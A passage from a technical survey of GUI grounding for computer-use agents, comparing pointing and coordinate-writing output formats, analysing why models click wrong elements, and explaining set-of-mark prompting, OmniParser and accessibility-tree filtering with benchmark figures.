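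In *GUI-AIMA*, Zhou, Lai and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model's existing attention heads to point, so they didn't need the added networks. Hundreds of these heads already draw information from the image. An extra token after the instruction attends to the screenshot, and the program averages its attention over all the heads, giving more weight to those that link the instruction strongly to the image. With 3 billion parameters, GUI-AIMA scored 53.8% in one pass and 61.5% with a second pass on an enlarged crop. It took 0.78 seconds per screenshot on one graphics card, compared with 1.14 seconds for writing coordinates, but used more memory.

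In *MolmoPoint*, Clark, Yang and colleagues (2026) made up for the coarse squares by having the model point in three steps. The first token selects a square of 28 by 28 pixels. The second selects one of the four 14-pixel squares inside it, using more detailed features from the vision encoder. The third selects one of nine positions in a 3 by 3 grid within that smaller square. These positions are about 4.7 pixels apart, so the rounding error is at most 2.3 pixels in each direction, slightly more than the error from a 0 to 1000 scale on a 3840-pixel-wide screen. Each point takes three tokens instead of the eight needed for six digits and two spaces.

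MolmoPoint, which points instead of writing coordinates, also handled larger images better. When Clark and colleagues divided each screenshot into more pieces than in training, its score rose from 60.2% to 61.1%. Models that wrote coordinates fell below 10%, presumably because they couldn't match the larger set of pieces to the numbers they had learned.

### Does the format or the training matter more?

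Scores from different papers can't answer the question, because the models differ in data, size and training. Even the same model can score differently, as the small version of GUI-G2 does on ScreenSpot-Pro, where it hits 37.8% of targets according to its developers and 25.5% according to Zhou and colleagues. Comparisons within one paper are more useful when they keep the base model and the data the same.

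Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made one of the best-controlled comparisons in *Recurrent Latent Visual Search for GUI Grounding*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same 100,000 examples, once to write coordinates and once to choose squares. The table shows their result beside the comparisons for GUI-Actor and MolmoPoint.

| Comparison | Test | Written coordinates | Pointing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
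| GUI-Actor, 7B | ScreenSpot-Pro | 15.6% | 40.7% | 25.1 points |
| MolmoPoint, 8B, before screen training | ScreenSpot-Pro | 30.4% | 36.4% | 6.0 points |
| MolmoPoint, 8B, after screen training | ScreenSpot-Pro | 52.3% | 60.2% | 7.9 points |
| Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 7B | Average of five benchmarks | 61.6% | 65.3% | 3.7 points |

The 25-point difference is misleading. The written-coordinate model in that comparison was a retrained version of Aguvis-7B, whose published score was 22.9%. The retrained version scored 18.8% early in training and then declined. Other models that write coordinates and start from Qwen2-VL-7B did far better, including UGround-V1-7B at 31.1% and UI-TARS-7B at 35.7%. GUI-Actor leads UI-TARS-7B by only 5 points, although UI-TARS-7B had much more training data, some of it private. In the other rows, which are more credible, the benefit of pointing is roughly 4 to 8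 points.

Training on screenshots made a bigger difference than output format in the MolmoPoint experiment. The same 36,000 synthetic screenshots added 21.9 points to the version that wrote coordinates and 23.8 to the one that pointed. The comparison isn't perfect, because the two versions had somewhat different general training beforehand, but the gap between the two effects is large. The advantage of pointing also grew slightly after the screenshot training, so the extra data didn't make the format irrelevant.

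*Hi-Token* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of the format from that of reinforcement learning, in tests on photographs. It writes positions as digits, but each digit's token also states its axis and place, such as "tens digit of x, 7". The paper compares this with a vocabulary of 1,000 location tokens, one per coordinate. With ordinary training, the share of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5 was 64.1% for location tokens, 74.0% for location tokens after extra tuning, and 79.0% for the labelled digits. Two thirds of the format's apparent benefit therefore came from poor tuning of the baseline.

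Reinforcement learning with a reward for accurate boxes then raised the figure from 79.0% to 93.1%, nearly three times the five-point gain from the format. For very tight boxes, with an IoU of at least 0.95, the format added 5.4 points and the reward added 1.7. The study didn't test ordinary digits without labels, so it can't show how much worse those would have been.

The format probably matters most when examples are scarce, because a model needs many of them to learn to turn positions into numbers. When Clark and colleagues trained both versions on only 8,192 pointing examples, the one with special tokens led by about 20 points. After full training, it led by 2 points on one test with photographs and by 4 on another.

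Plentiful data and reinforcement learning can more than make up for the remaining disadvantage of writing digits. Two open-weight models of MolmoPoint's size that write coordinates, MAI-UI-8B and UI-Venus-1.5-8B, score 65.8% and 68.4% on ScreenSpot-Pro, while MolmoPoint scores 61.1%. Clark and colleagues attribute the higher scores to large private datasets and more elaborate training, including reinforcement learning. A group with a small model and little data therefore has good reason to replace digits with pointing. The matched comparisons on screens all used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, so it is unknown how much, if at all, pointing would help a model as strong as GPT-6 Astra.

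## Why does a model click the wrong element?

Point-in-box scoring counts a click five pixels below the Submit button and a click on the Cancel button beside it as the same failure. Usually nothing happens when the model chooses the right element but places the click badly, whereas choosing the wrong element triggers the wrong action. Sharper images and finer output formats help more with placing the click than with choosing the right element. In the zooming tests described earlier, even perfectly centred crops left more than half of one model's misses uncorrected.

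### Telling a near miss from a wrong choice

A benchmark records where the model clicked but not what it was trying to click, so researchers have to infer that from other evidence.

A model's written reasoning can show whether it chose the wrong element or missed the right one. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how agents fail, counts a grounding error only when the reasoning names the right target and the click misses it. This method works only for models that write out their reasoning and act on what they write.

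Errors can also be classified by where the click landed. *MedSPOT* (2026), a test on medical software, labels a prediction in the top 12% of the screen "toolbar confusion". This rule is easy to compute but doesn't reveal the cause, because a model that aims at a toolbar button and misses by a few pixels would get the same label as one that confuses the toolbar with the workspace.

The model's confidence may be a third way to tell a slightly misplaced click from a confused choice. *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness* (2025) measures how sharply the probabilities peak while a model writes its answer. The idea is that the peaks should be as sharp for a slightly misplaced click as for a correct one, and less sharp for a confused choice. The results for ShowUI-2B, a small model trained for screens, fit this, with an average sharpness of 0.59 for correct answers,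 0.54 for slightly misplaced ones and 0.40 for the rest. For Qwen2-VL-7B the averages were 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32, with a spread of about 0.28 around each, so the measure can't sort that model's errors.

Benchmark designers can also separate the causes in advance by asking different kinds of question. *VenusBench-GD* (2025) has six tasks, including finding an element by its description, by its position, or by its function, and refusing when the target is absent.

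### Most misses land on another element

*ConClick* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of where wrong clicks go. It tested ten open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on five sets of screenshots, including ScreenSpot-Pro, UI-Vision and OSWorld-G, and collected 161,640 predictions. The detection program OmniParser-v2 drew boxes around the elements on each screen. A miss inside one of these boxes counted as a click on another element, and any other miss counted as background.

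The team also split misses into near and far, counting a miss as near if it fell inside a rectangle three times as wide and three times as high as the target. For the Submit button, which is 120 by 40 pixels, this rectangle runs from 440 to 800 across and from 570 to 690 down. A click at (620, 655) is a near miss on the background, and a click on a Cancel button centred at (480, 630) is a near miss on another element. A far miss can still be close in pixels if the target is small. For a 24-pixel icon, the rectangle reaches only 36 pixels from the centre, so a click on the second icon along a toolbar may count as far.

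On average, 74% to 88% of misses landed on another element, depending on the dataset. The share was at least 64% for every model on every dataset, and clicks on other elements far from the target were always the largest group of misses. Crowded screens don't explain this, because uniformly random clicks on the same screens would have hit an element only 23% to 39% of the time.

The models also tended to pick the same wrong element. In 55% to 79% of the examples that at least two models missed, two or more models chose the same wrong element. In 13% to 28% of the examples that at least five models missed, five or more chose the same one. Several of the ten models share a base model and training data, so some agreement is expected.

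The models' agreement could also mean that they are right and the label is wrong. To check, the team showed Gemini 3.5 Flash 500 screenshots with both the labelled target and the clicked element marked. In 94% of them, Gemini judged that only the labelled target fitted the instruction. Two people also reviewed 100 clicks that the program had classed as off target and confirmed that 92 were.

The figures are less reliable as evidence of harm. OmniParser-v2 draws boxes around text as well as icons, so a click on a harmless heading counts the same as a click on "Pay now". In a dense toolbar, a slightly misplaced click can land on the next button even if the model chose the right one. Errors were at least 2.7 times as dense near the target as elsewhere, so some are probably misplaced clicks of this kind. But errors far from the target were more numerous, and near misses can't explain those.

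### Finding rival targets by covering the screen

In *BAMI*, Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause of each error with a method called Masked Prediction Distribution. They covered random parts of a screenshot and had the model locate the target again, repeating this 300 times per example, then mapped the answers to see where they cluster. This takes about 20 minutes per example on one graphics card. Shapley values, a standard way to measure how much each part of an input contributes to an answer, would have taken about ten hours.

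The team applied this to 50 errors by TianXi-Action-7B, an open model trained for clicking, on ScreenSpot-Pro.

| Category | Errors | Description | Example instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 27 (54%) | Similar regions or misleading wording distract the model | "Show power options" |
| Precision | 10 (20%) | The model finds the target, but its answers are offset | "Zoom in plot" |
| Knowledge gap | 7 (14%) | The model doesn't recognise the target | "Launchpad" |
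| Others | 6 (12%) | No clear pattern | |

The 54% is based on only 50 errors, so its margin of error is about 14 points either way. All the errors come from one model, and two people reading the same maps could classify a borderline case differently. Even so, the result agrees with the much larger *ConClick* count. A model that doesn't recognise its target usually clicks something else on the screen, so at least some of the "knowledge gap" errors would also count as clicks on another element.

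A model that seems distracted by a similar icon may not know which of the two means "export". TianXi-Action-7B hit 76.0% of the text targets in software-development programs but only 21.4% of the icons, so unfamiliar symbols may have caused some of the 27 ambiguity errors. *GUI Knowledge Bench* (2025) treats missing knowledge of interfaces as a primary cause of agent failure, and one that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning do little to fix.

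### Helping the model choose

*BAMI* first tried to fix the errors by adding text. In one test, a language model expanded vague instructions, and in another, the input included a written description of the screen's elements. Neither improved accuracy significantly, and some answers became worse.

Their final method works on the image instead:

1. The model answers once, and the program crops the screenshot around the answer, keeping 50% to 70% of it.
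2. The model answers again on the crop. The program covers the box it chose and asks again, so the next answer has to be somewhere else. This gives two or three candidates.
3. A second model, such as GPT-5, picks one. Its prompt contains rules, such as preferring interactive elements to plain labels.
4. The program crops around the chosen box and repeats the process once.

Combining cropping with choosing among candidates raised TianXi-Action-7B from 51.9% to 57.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 55.2% for cropping alone and 54.3% for choosing alone. Accuracy was only 55.7% when the second model got a plain prompt without the rules or the request to reason step by step. A Qwen3-VL-8B model trained for the choosing step did nearly as well as GPT-5, at 56.2%.

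Having a second model choose among candidate elements fixes only a small part of the distraction problem. TianXi-Action-7B misses about 760 of the 1,581 targets. If 54% of those misses come from distraction, that is about 410 targets, but the choosing step alone fixed a net 38. Either the right element often isn't among the candidates, or the second model often prefers the same wrong one. The second explanation is plausible because *ConClick* found that different models share their mistakes.

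*ConClick* tried to correct the preference itself through training. It ran two models, GTA1-7B and GUI-Libra-8B, on training screenshots and kept the cases where both clicked the same wrong element and Gemini 3.5 Flash confirmed the label. This gave 4,292 pairs of a target and that wrong element. *ConClick* then added an equal number of ordinary examples.

During training on the pairs, the program also computes a score S for each region of the screen from the model's attention to it. One part of the added loss is

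log(1 + exp(m + S(wrong) − S(right))), with m = 0.3.

This part of the loss is 0.85 if the two elements score the same and 0.17 if the right one leads by 2. Training therefore keeps widening the gap until the right element is clearly ahead, whereas the ordinary loss on the digits doesn't compare the two elements. The other part compares the target with several high-scoring regions at once.

The table shows where Qwen3-VL-8B's clicks on ScreenSpot-Pro landed after each change. The last column includes failed answers.

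| Version | On the target | On another element | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.7% | 33.8% | 11.5% |
| Trained on random ordinary examples | 59.9% | 32.6% | 7.5% |
| Trained on the chosen examples, ordinary loss | 62.4% | 32.3% | 5.3% |
| Trained on the chosen examples, added loss | 66.0% | 30.3% | 3.7% |
| The same, with second looks at crops | 72.4% | 25.9% | 1.8% |

Training on the same number of random examples produced nearly half of the 11.3-point gain, so that part did not depend on tempting alternatives. Training with tempting alternatives removed mostly background clicks. It reduced clicks on other elements by only 3.5 points, although it was designed to prevent them. The last row adds ReClick, in which the model looks again at three enlarged crops and the program keeps the answer with the most support from the other views. ReClick reduced wrong-element clicks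 by a further 4.4 points.

As the model improved during training, clicks on the wrong element rose from 75% to 94% of its misses. If stronger models follow the same pattern, most of GPT-6 Astra's remaining misses on ScreenSpot-Pro are also clicks on the wrong element, but no one has published such a breakdown for a leading commercial model.

### Instructions that describe a position

People often identify a control by what is next to it, as in "the box under your name". Models are much worse at following such instructions than at finding an element by its own label. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, April 2026) measured the difference on 390 steps from Mind2Web's saved web pages. Each step has a direct instruction, such as "Click on 'Submit' button", and a relational one, such as "Click on the button above 'Email'". The team reviewed every step by hand and rejected ambiguous ones.

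The tests covered Qwen2.5-VL-7B and two versions of it that developers had trained further to work with screens. The results below are averages of runs with and without written reasoning.

| Model | Direct instruction | Relational instruction | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B | 92.8% | 65.8% | 27.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9% | 45.0% | 41.9 points |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0% | 35.0% | 56.0 points |

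The study has no human score, so some of the drop could come from instructions that remained ambiguous. Ambiguity can't explain all of it, because all three models received the same instructions and GTA1-7B got nearly twice as many right as UI-TARS-1.5-7B. UI-TARS-1.5-7B also did worse than the Qwen model it came from, despite extensive training on screens. It may have learned to match words in the instruction to words on the page, which works for direct instructions but makes it click the landmark when the instruction is relational. GTA1-7B started from UI-TARS-1.5-7B and added reinforcement learning with a reward for correct clicks, which may have corrected this, though its training data also differed.

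The team also changed the pages' appearance. Showing a page at 70% zoom lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 points on average. Across all the runs, it changed 726 answers, 485 from right to wrong and 241 from wrong to right. New styles and button orders changed 698, but nearly as many improved as worsened. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models memorise positions at a fixed scale. A simpler explanation is that zooming out makes every target smaller, which lowers accuracy even if the models memorise nothing.

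They sorted examples of the failures into types, without counting them:

- **Right element, invented position.** For "Notifications", a model correctly wrote that the entry was in the left sidebar below "Privacy and data", then clicked somewhere else.
- **Wrong direction.** For the link to the left of "Side effects", a model correctly named the link "Interactions" and then clicked a link on the right.
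- **Matching text.** For the "First Name" text box, a model clicked the words "First Name" above the box.
- **Similar looks.** A model mistook a pale button with faint text for a search box.
- **Misleading reasoning.** A model wrote that the Verizon image was "at the bottom" of the product details, and then clicked an unrelated image at the bottom of the screen.

The first two are the hardest to classify as either bad placement or bad choice, because the model describes the right element but clicks on a different part of the page. This could happen because identifying an object and producing its coordinates depend partly on different parts of the network, as the studies of model internals described earlier suggest. The mismatch also means that a model's reasoning doesn't reliably predict where it will click.

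Reasoning before the click helped two of the models on relational instructions. It cut UI-TARS-1.5-7B's drop from 63.3 points to 48.7. But it made GTA1-7B worse on both kinds of instruction, possibly because that model had learned to answer with coordinates alone.

In *Do GUI Grounders Truly Understand UI Elements?*, Jandial, Li and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of the problem on 100 Windows screenshots. For one element on each screenshot, they wrote about 17 valid descriptions using its appearance, neighbours and section. OpenAI's Operator, an early computer-use agent, missed on 13.5% of the descriptions, UI-TARS-1.5-7B on 20.6% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 41.2%. When only the wording of the instructions changed, ten of the twelve models missed less than 7%. Cropping the screenshot around the element gave no clear benefit, as one would expect if models struggle to work out which element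 the description fits.

These miss rates are lower than in *GUI-Perturbed* partly because Jandial and colleagues chose large, clearly visible elements. They also found that descriptions giving only relative position, such as "icon between list and sidebar", often fitted more than one element, so they added visual details so that each description fitted only one.

### A test of seven spatial relations

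GUI-Primitives, the August 2026 benchmark by Jahin and Parvez, tests spatial relations in isolation with 497 pairs of instructions. The two instructions in a pair share a screenshot and a landmark, but the relation changes, for example from "left of" to "right of", and so does the correct element. A model that always clicks the most prominent element can get at most one instruction in each pair right. Of the 994 instructions, 704 use screens drawn by a program and 290 use real screens from UI-Vision.

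Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of the 19 models at 31.3%, ahead of GPT-5 at 26.5% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 22.0%. The table combines all the models' answers and shows how often the click landed in the correct box, in the box that would have been correct for the paired instruction, or in neither. The few remaining answers contained no usable coordinates.

| Relation | Correct box | Paired box | Neither |
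|---|---|---|---|
| First or second in a list | 31.1% | 6.8% | 60.3% |
| Above or below | 16.1% | 1.7% | 79.2% |
| Left or right | 14.8% | 1.6% | 83.2% |
| Nearest or farthest | 6.1% | 0.7% | 92.4% |
| Fully visible or partly hidden | 6.1% | 4.9% | 88.1% |
| Same row or same column | 4.7% | 1.7% | 92.5% |
| Inside or outside a panel | 3.2% | 2.6% | 91.9% |

In most of the rows, models rarely confused the two boxes. When a click for "left" or "right" landed in one of them, it was the correct one 90% of the time. On the instructions that human reviewers approved, Claude Opus 4.7 clicked in one of the boxes 62 times and chose correctly 60 times. For hidden elements and panels, the choice was no better than chance. Jahin and Parvez conclude that the main difficulty is finding the candidates rather than understanding the relation. But they did not check what the clicks that missed both boxes hit,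 and the *ConClick* results suggest that most of them hit other elements.

Some errors do show a model ignoring the relation. Among Claude Opus 4.7's misses, 28% landed on or close to the landmark, as if "the element above Replace" meant "Replace". Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 gave almost the same point for both instructions in about a quarter of the pairs they failed. Prompting Qwen2.5-VL-7B to work through the relation before answering raised its score by only 0.5 points. It described the relation correctly but still wrote the wrong coordinates, as in *GUI-Perturbed*.

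On GUI-Primitives, 15 of the 19 models did better on "left of" than on "right of", and the average gap across all 19 was 17 points. Jahin and Parvez suggest that models expect important controls on the left, where Western interfaces often put them. But *GUI-Perturbed* found that "right" was easier than "left" or "above". The results probably differ because nearly all the hits in GUI-Primitives are on synthetic screens, which always have a list down the left side, while the *GUI-Perturbed* pages are real websites. Neither result is good evidence of a general preference for one side.

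### What marking the two candidates changed

Jahin and Parvez then drew a numbered mark on each of the two boxes and asked the model for a number instead of coordinates. A model that guessed would be right half the time.

| Model | Coordinates | Two marks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22% | 57% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 10% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31% | 40% |

Only GPT-5 did clearly better than guessing, while the two smaller models ended up close to chance despite large gains. On list positions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 81% to about 49%, so it apparently couldn't connect the marks to the question.

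Claude Opus 4.7 answered about 79 of 196 instructions correctly, fewer than the 98 or so expected from guessing. A fault in how the program read its answers, or in how the model understood the request, seems more likely than Jahin and Parvez's suggestion that the model already applies the same logic without marks. Their suggestion can't explain a score below chance from a model that had picked the correct box 60 times out of 62.

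The marks also remove the need both to search the screen and to write coordinates, so we can't tell from GPT-5's 57-point gain which of the two had held it back. Choosing between two marks is also far easier than choosing among the dozens that a real agent faces.

### Why the scores are so much lower than on ScreenSpot-Pro

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scores 79.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro without tools, two and a half times its score on the synthetic images here. The median synthetic target covers 1.3% of the image, many times the ScreenSpot-Pro average, so small targets don't explain the lower score.

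Many of the instructions probably have more than one reasonable answer. "Select the control aligned in the same row as 'Paste'" fits every other button in that row, and the element "farthest from" something depends on what counts as an element. The model sees the whole screen, but only one of the two boxes counts as correct. People scored 96.9%, but they only had to choose between the two boxes, which is much easier. Five annotators judged 185 of 196 instructions unambiguous, though if they were shown the two boxes, they may not have considered the rest of the screen. The least ambiguous relation, first and second positions in a list, had the highest scores, with the top five models reaching 80% to 83%.

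The low scores on real screenshots need a separate explanation. Of the seven models with separate results for real and synthetic screens, six hit none of the 290 real targets and Qwen2.5-VL-7B hit 2.8%. One of the six, OS-Atlas-7B, hits 18.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro, where the targets are about as small. Even if relational instructions lowered its accuracy as much as they lowered UI-TARS-1.5-7B's in *GUI-Perturbed*, it should have hit about 20 of the 290, so its score of zero suggests a fault in the test.

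Jahin and Parvez describe accuracy on real screens as essentially zero for every model, but their counts contradict this. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7 together hit about 64 targets in roughly 580 attempts, or 11%, so the labels can't all be in the wrong place. Ambiguous instructions probably account for part of the shortfall, and the prompt may account for more. It asks every model for pixel coordinates, while Gemini and Qwen2-VL, on which OS-Atlas-7B is built, normally use a scale from 0 to 1000. The program assumes each family's usual format when converting answers, so if one of these models followed the prompt and wrote pixels, its answer would be converted wrongly. The five highest scores all belong to models that normally write pixels, but that group includes the strongest models anyway.

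Image resizing by the providers is a smaller factor. The benchmark's images may still be slightly too large for the older Claude models and GPT-5, though not for Claude Opus 4.7. Any resulting offset in the coordinates may explain part of GPT-5's large gain from marks, which need no coordinates. It can't explain the zero scores of OS-Atlas-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, because Jahin and Parvez ran those models themselves.

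The synthetic screens have the opposite weakness. They are so alike that a model can hit some targets without seeing the right screenshot. When Jahin and Parvez replaced each screenshot with one from another item with the same relation, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still hit 14.8% of the targets, down from 22.0%. About two thirds of its score may therefore reflect the shared layout. The 31% is a poor estimate of how often Claude Opus 4.7 would find "the button to the right of Save" on a real screen. The *GUI-Perturbed* range of 35% to 66% comes from weaker models but is probably a better guide to how much such instructions reduce accuracy.

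## How do set-of-mark prompting and DOM-based selection work, and how do they fail?

In both set-of-mark prompting and selection from the DOM or accessibility tree, the model chooses from a list instead of searching for a position. It usually writes no coordinates, so it can't get a digit wrong or use the wrong coordinate frame. But it can choose only what is on the list, and it has to match each entry to the right thing on the screen.

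An invented toolbar shows how this plays out. It belongs to a drawing program that runs in a web browser, and its controls are, from left to right:

- Save, an ordinary button with its name on it
- Undo and Redo, two mirror-image arrows without text
- Pin, a pale icon 12 pixels wide that keeps the toolbar in place
- Brush size, a slider
- Colour, a strip from red to violet that the program paints onto a canvas, where the position of the click determines the colour
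- Share, a button with text, which a "What's new" pop-up currently covers

### Choosing a number

Yang and colleagues developed set-of-mark prompting on photographs, and their procedure ends when the model names a region. Agents that operate screens add a click:

1. Software finds candidate regions and stores the box around each. Yang and colleagues used segmentation models, which divide a picture into objects and parts of objects.
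2. The software draws a different number on each region, starting with the smallest. It ignores any part of a region that a smaller one already occupies, and puts the number at the point farthest from the edges of what remains. If the number would hide a tiny region, it goes just beside it.
3. The model receives the marked screenshot and an instruction such as "save the drawing", and answers "1".
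4. The program looks up box 1 and clicks its centre, ((l + r)/2, (t + b)/2).

The model needs to be good at reading marks. In 2023 GPT-4V could read them, but two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, hardly could. The style of the marks also matters. When Yang and colleagues added a box outline to each number and shaded region, GPT-4V's accuracy at matching phrases to objects in photographs rose from 84.4% to 89.2%, or about 13 more correct answers out of 274.

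### Where the candidates come from

On a web page, the DOM gives the exact rectangle of every link and button. On a desktop, the accessibility tree can do the same. *OSWorld* (2024), a desktop benchmark, draws numbered boxes around the elements in the tree and sends the model a text list with each element's number, type, name and text. If neither structure is available, a detector has to find the controls in the screenshot. *Windows Agent Arena* (2024), a benchmark of Windows tasks, tested agents with marks from the Windows accessibility tree, from several detectors and from OmniParser.

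The POINTS-GUI-G and *ConClick* teams used OmniParser, a Microsoft program, to check labels and clicks. *OmniParser for Pure Vision Based GUI Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes its three parts. The first is a detector that draws boxes around anything that looks clickable. The team trained it on about 67,000 screenshots of popular web pages, taking the correct boxes from each page's DOM. The second is a text-recognition module that finds and reads the text on the screen. OmniParser merges the two sets of boxes, removes those that overlap by more than 90%, and numbers the rest. The third is a captioning model that describes each icon in words, for example as "Photos, a photo-sharing application". The agent's language model receives both the numbered screenshot and the descriptions. Because so much of the work happens before the language model is involved, *OmniParser V2* (Lu,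 Dhome-Casanova and colleagues) presents the newer version as a way to turn any language model into a computer-use agent.

### What goes wrong with marks

The model can't choose an element that has no mark, so its accuracy is at most

share of targets with a mark × share of those for which the model gives the right number.

On desktop screenshots, *TargetFinder* (2026) measured a recall of 65.1% and a precision of 75.3% for OmniParser's detector. An agent relying on those boxes would have no numbered mark for about a third of the controls. The paper's own rival detector did better after training on only 468 images, and the paper attributes OmniParser's weaker results to its web-only training data. The test left out OmniParser's text recognition, which would probably recover some controls with text labels but also adds many false boxes.

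Other tests produced different figures. *GUI-360°* (2025) reports an F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, of just above 0.40 for both versions of OmniParser. General models such as GPT-5 scored between 0.019 and 0.128 when they had to find the elements themselves. On phones, *Scalable Video-to-Dataset Generation for Cross-Platform Mobile Agents* (2025) found that OmniParser missed only about 8% of targets, often home-screen icons and controls at the bottom of the screen. The tests used different screens and scoring, so a developer can't use any one of them to predict the miss rate for a new program.

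Missing marks can also lead to wrong clicks. When the target had no mark, Zheng and colleagues expected GPT-4V to answer "NA", but it sometimes answered that the target was inside a box and gave a made-up number for it. So if the toolbar's pale Pin icon has no mark, the agent may click something else instead of reporting that it can't find Pin.

A model can give the wrong number even when every target has a mark. Lu and colleagues tested this with 112 instructions, each describing an element that OmniParser had marked.

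| Marks on the screen | GPT-4V with marks only | GPT-4V with marks and text descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 91.3% | 100% |
| 10 to 40 | 69.2% | 94.9% |
| More than 40 | 62.0% | 90.0% |
| All | 70.5% | 93.8% |

The text descriptions clearly help, because the model can match words to words instead of working out which number belongs to which icon. But the measured gain may be inflated. Lu and colleagues trained the captioning model on icons cut from ScreenSpot, and the test screenshots also come from ScreenSpot, so the model may have seen some of the test icons in training. GPT-4V is also an old model. The newer GPT-5 did well at choosing between two marks, but Jahin and Parvez warn that this may not carry over to realistic screens with many marks.

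Some errors come from where a mark is placed. In one of Yang and colleagues' photographs, a person and the backpack they are wearing each have a numbered mark. When asked for the person, GPT-4V gave the backpack's number, which was on the person's upper body. Buttons inside panels and icons inside buttons create the same ambiguity on a screen.

Marks also cover what they label. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), which draws on experience running a commercial browser agent, reports that marks work well on pages with a handful of controls, but overlap and make the screenshot unreadable on a date picker with cells 24 pixels wide. Numeric marks can also be confused with the dates, since the cell for the 14th might be marked 37. Yang and colleagues advise against using numbers as marks on images full of numbers, or letters on images of documents. That leaves few good options for a spreadsheet,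 where *OSWorld* suggests that marks on the many cells may add enough noise to cancel out their benefit.

Developers can offset the clutter by sending the original screenshot along with the marked one, though the model then has to process a second image. *Beyond Binary* (2026), which trains a model to judge proposed clicks, draws a single red circle on a separate copy of the screenshot for each proposal. This removes any doubt about which mark belongs to which element, but it needs one image per proposal, so it suits a short list of proposals better than every element on a screen.

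Lu and colleagues describe three more failures:

- A phone screen showed seven identical switches for seven alarms. The switch for 7:30 was number 27, but GPT-4V chose another, since nothing in the descriptions told them apart.
- The target was the word "MORE", but text recognition had put one box around a larger block of text containing it. The model would have had to choose that box, and the click at its centre missed the word.
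- The captioning model described a three-dot menu icon as "a loading or buffering indicator", because it processes each icon separately, without the rest of the screen.

Finally, some actions, such as drawing a line, dropping a pin on a map or placing the cursor between two letters, need a particular point where there is no element to mark. Choosing a numbered box gives only the point at its centre. In the toolbar, a mark on the Colour strip always selects green because green is at the strip's centre.

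### Choosing from a tree

An accessibility tree for the same toolbar might look like this:

```
toolbar "Drawing tools" [ref=e1]
  button "Save" [ref=e2]
  button [ref=e3]
  button [ref=e4]
  button "Pin" [ref=e5]
  slider "Brush size" [ref=e6]: 12
  canvas [ref=e7]
  button "Share" [ref=e8]
dialog "What's new" [ref=e9]
  button "Close" [ref=e10]
```

Each line gives an element's role, its name if it has one, and an identifier. The model saves the drawing with a command such as `click('e2')`. To type into a field, it adds the text, as in `fill('e20', 'hello')`.

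On a desktop, the program can sometimes act without using the mouse. In *Tactile*, Liu, Zhong and Shi (2026) describe a set of tools, most developed for macOS, that triggers a button's built-in press action if it has one. They also point out that a tree can record whether a control is enabled or selected. A screenshot may show the word "Send" without making clear whether it belongs to a working button.

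*OSWorld* uses the tree to give the model each element's position and size, and the model has to work out the click coordinates itself. For a button at (20, 10) that is 60 pixels wide and 30 high, the model adds half of each dimension and answers (50, 25). It doesn't need to find the button in an image, but it can still make an arithmetic error.

### Filtering the tree

A complete accessibility tree is too long to send to a model. In *OSWorld*, the raw tree runs to millions of tokens, most of them repeated attributes and markup. The filtered tree fits in 6,000 tokens for about 90% of screens.

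The tree is also much shorter than the page's HTML. In Vardanyan's example, a form field for a weight in kilograms took more than 100 lines of HTML but two lines in the accessibility tree. Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026), in *Read More, Think More*, measured the input to GPT-5.1 on workplace tasks such as ordering items and filling in forms. It averaged 6,720 tokens per step with the tree and 56,653 with HTML. Including a screenshot with the tree added only 726 tokens. The 6,720 tokens also include the agent's instructions, but the tree was probably still larger than the screenshot, contrary to Playwright's general claim.

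Filters combine simple rules. *OSWorld* drops elements that are invisible, unavailable or empty. The text-based agent in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) receives only visible, clickable elements that have an identifier. Its input is limited to 26,000 tokens, and when a task exceeds that, the software replaces the oldest steps with a short summary. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) removes a line of text when its parent's name already contains the same words, so a button called "Save" doesn't get a second line for the word "Save" inside it.

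Filtering the element list to save tokens can also remove the target. *ScaleCUA* (2025), which collects training data for computer-use agents, drops macOS elements whose text, description and value are all empty. This rule would delete Undo and Redo from the toolbar. Keeping only elements flagged as clickable is also risky. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, matched about 26,000 recorded taps on Android phones to elements in the accessibility tree. In 18.4% of cases, neither the element nor anything that contained it had a "clickable" flag, so a filter based on that flag could have removed the target. Some of those taps may have been mistakes, but probably not most.

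Filters can also destroy the grouping of elements. *Region4Web* (2026) criticises a widely used filter for removing all unnamed containers. On a checkout page, this could leave two "Edit" buttons in one flat list, with nothing to show which is for the delivery address and which is for the billing address. *Region4Web* keeps a container if at least two of its branches have visible content. It also labels unnamed images and links with their file name or web address, which would help identify Undo if its arrow were an image called undo.svg.

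### What goes wrong with trees

Programs that draw mainly on a canvas, such as Google Sheets, Figma and Canva, expose few or no controls, according to Vardanyan. Desktop software has the same problem without using a canvas. *AUTO-Explorer* (2025) found that the video editor Adobe Premiere Pro doesn't readily expose its controls through the Windows tree, so the team located the icons by comparing the screen with image files from the program's installation folder. *ScaleCUA* reports that Apple's own System Settings draws controls that don't appear in the macOS tree.

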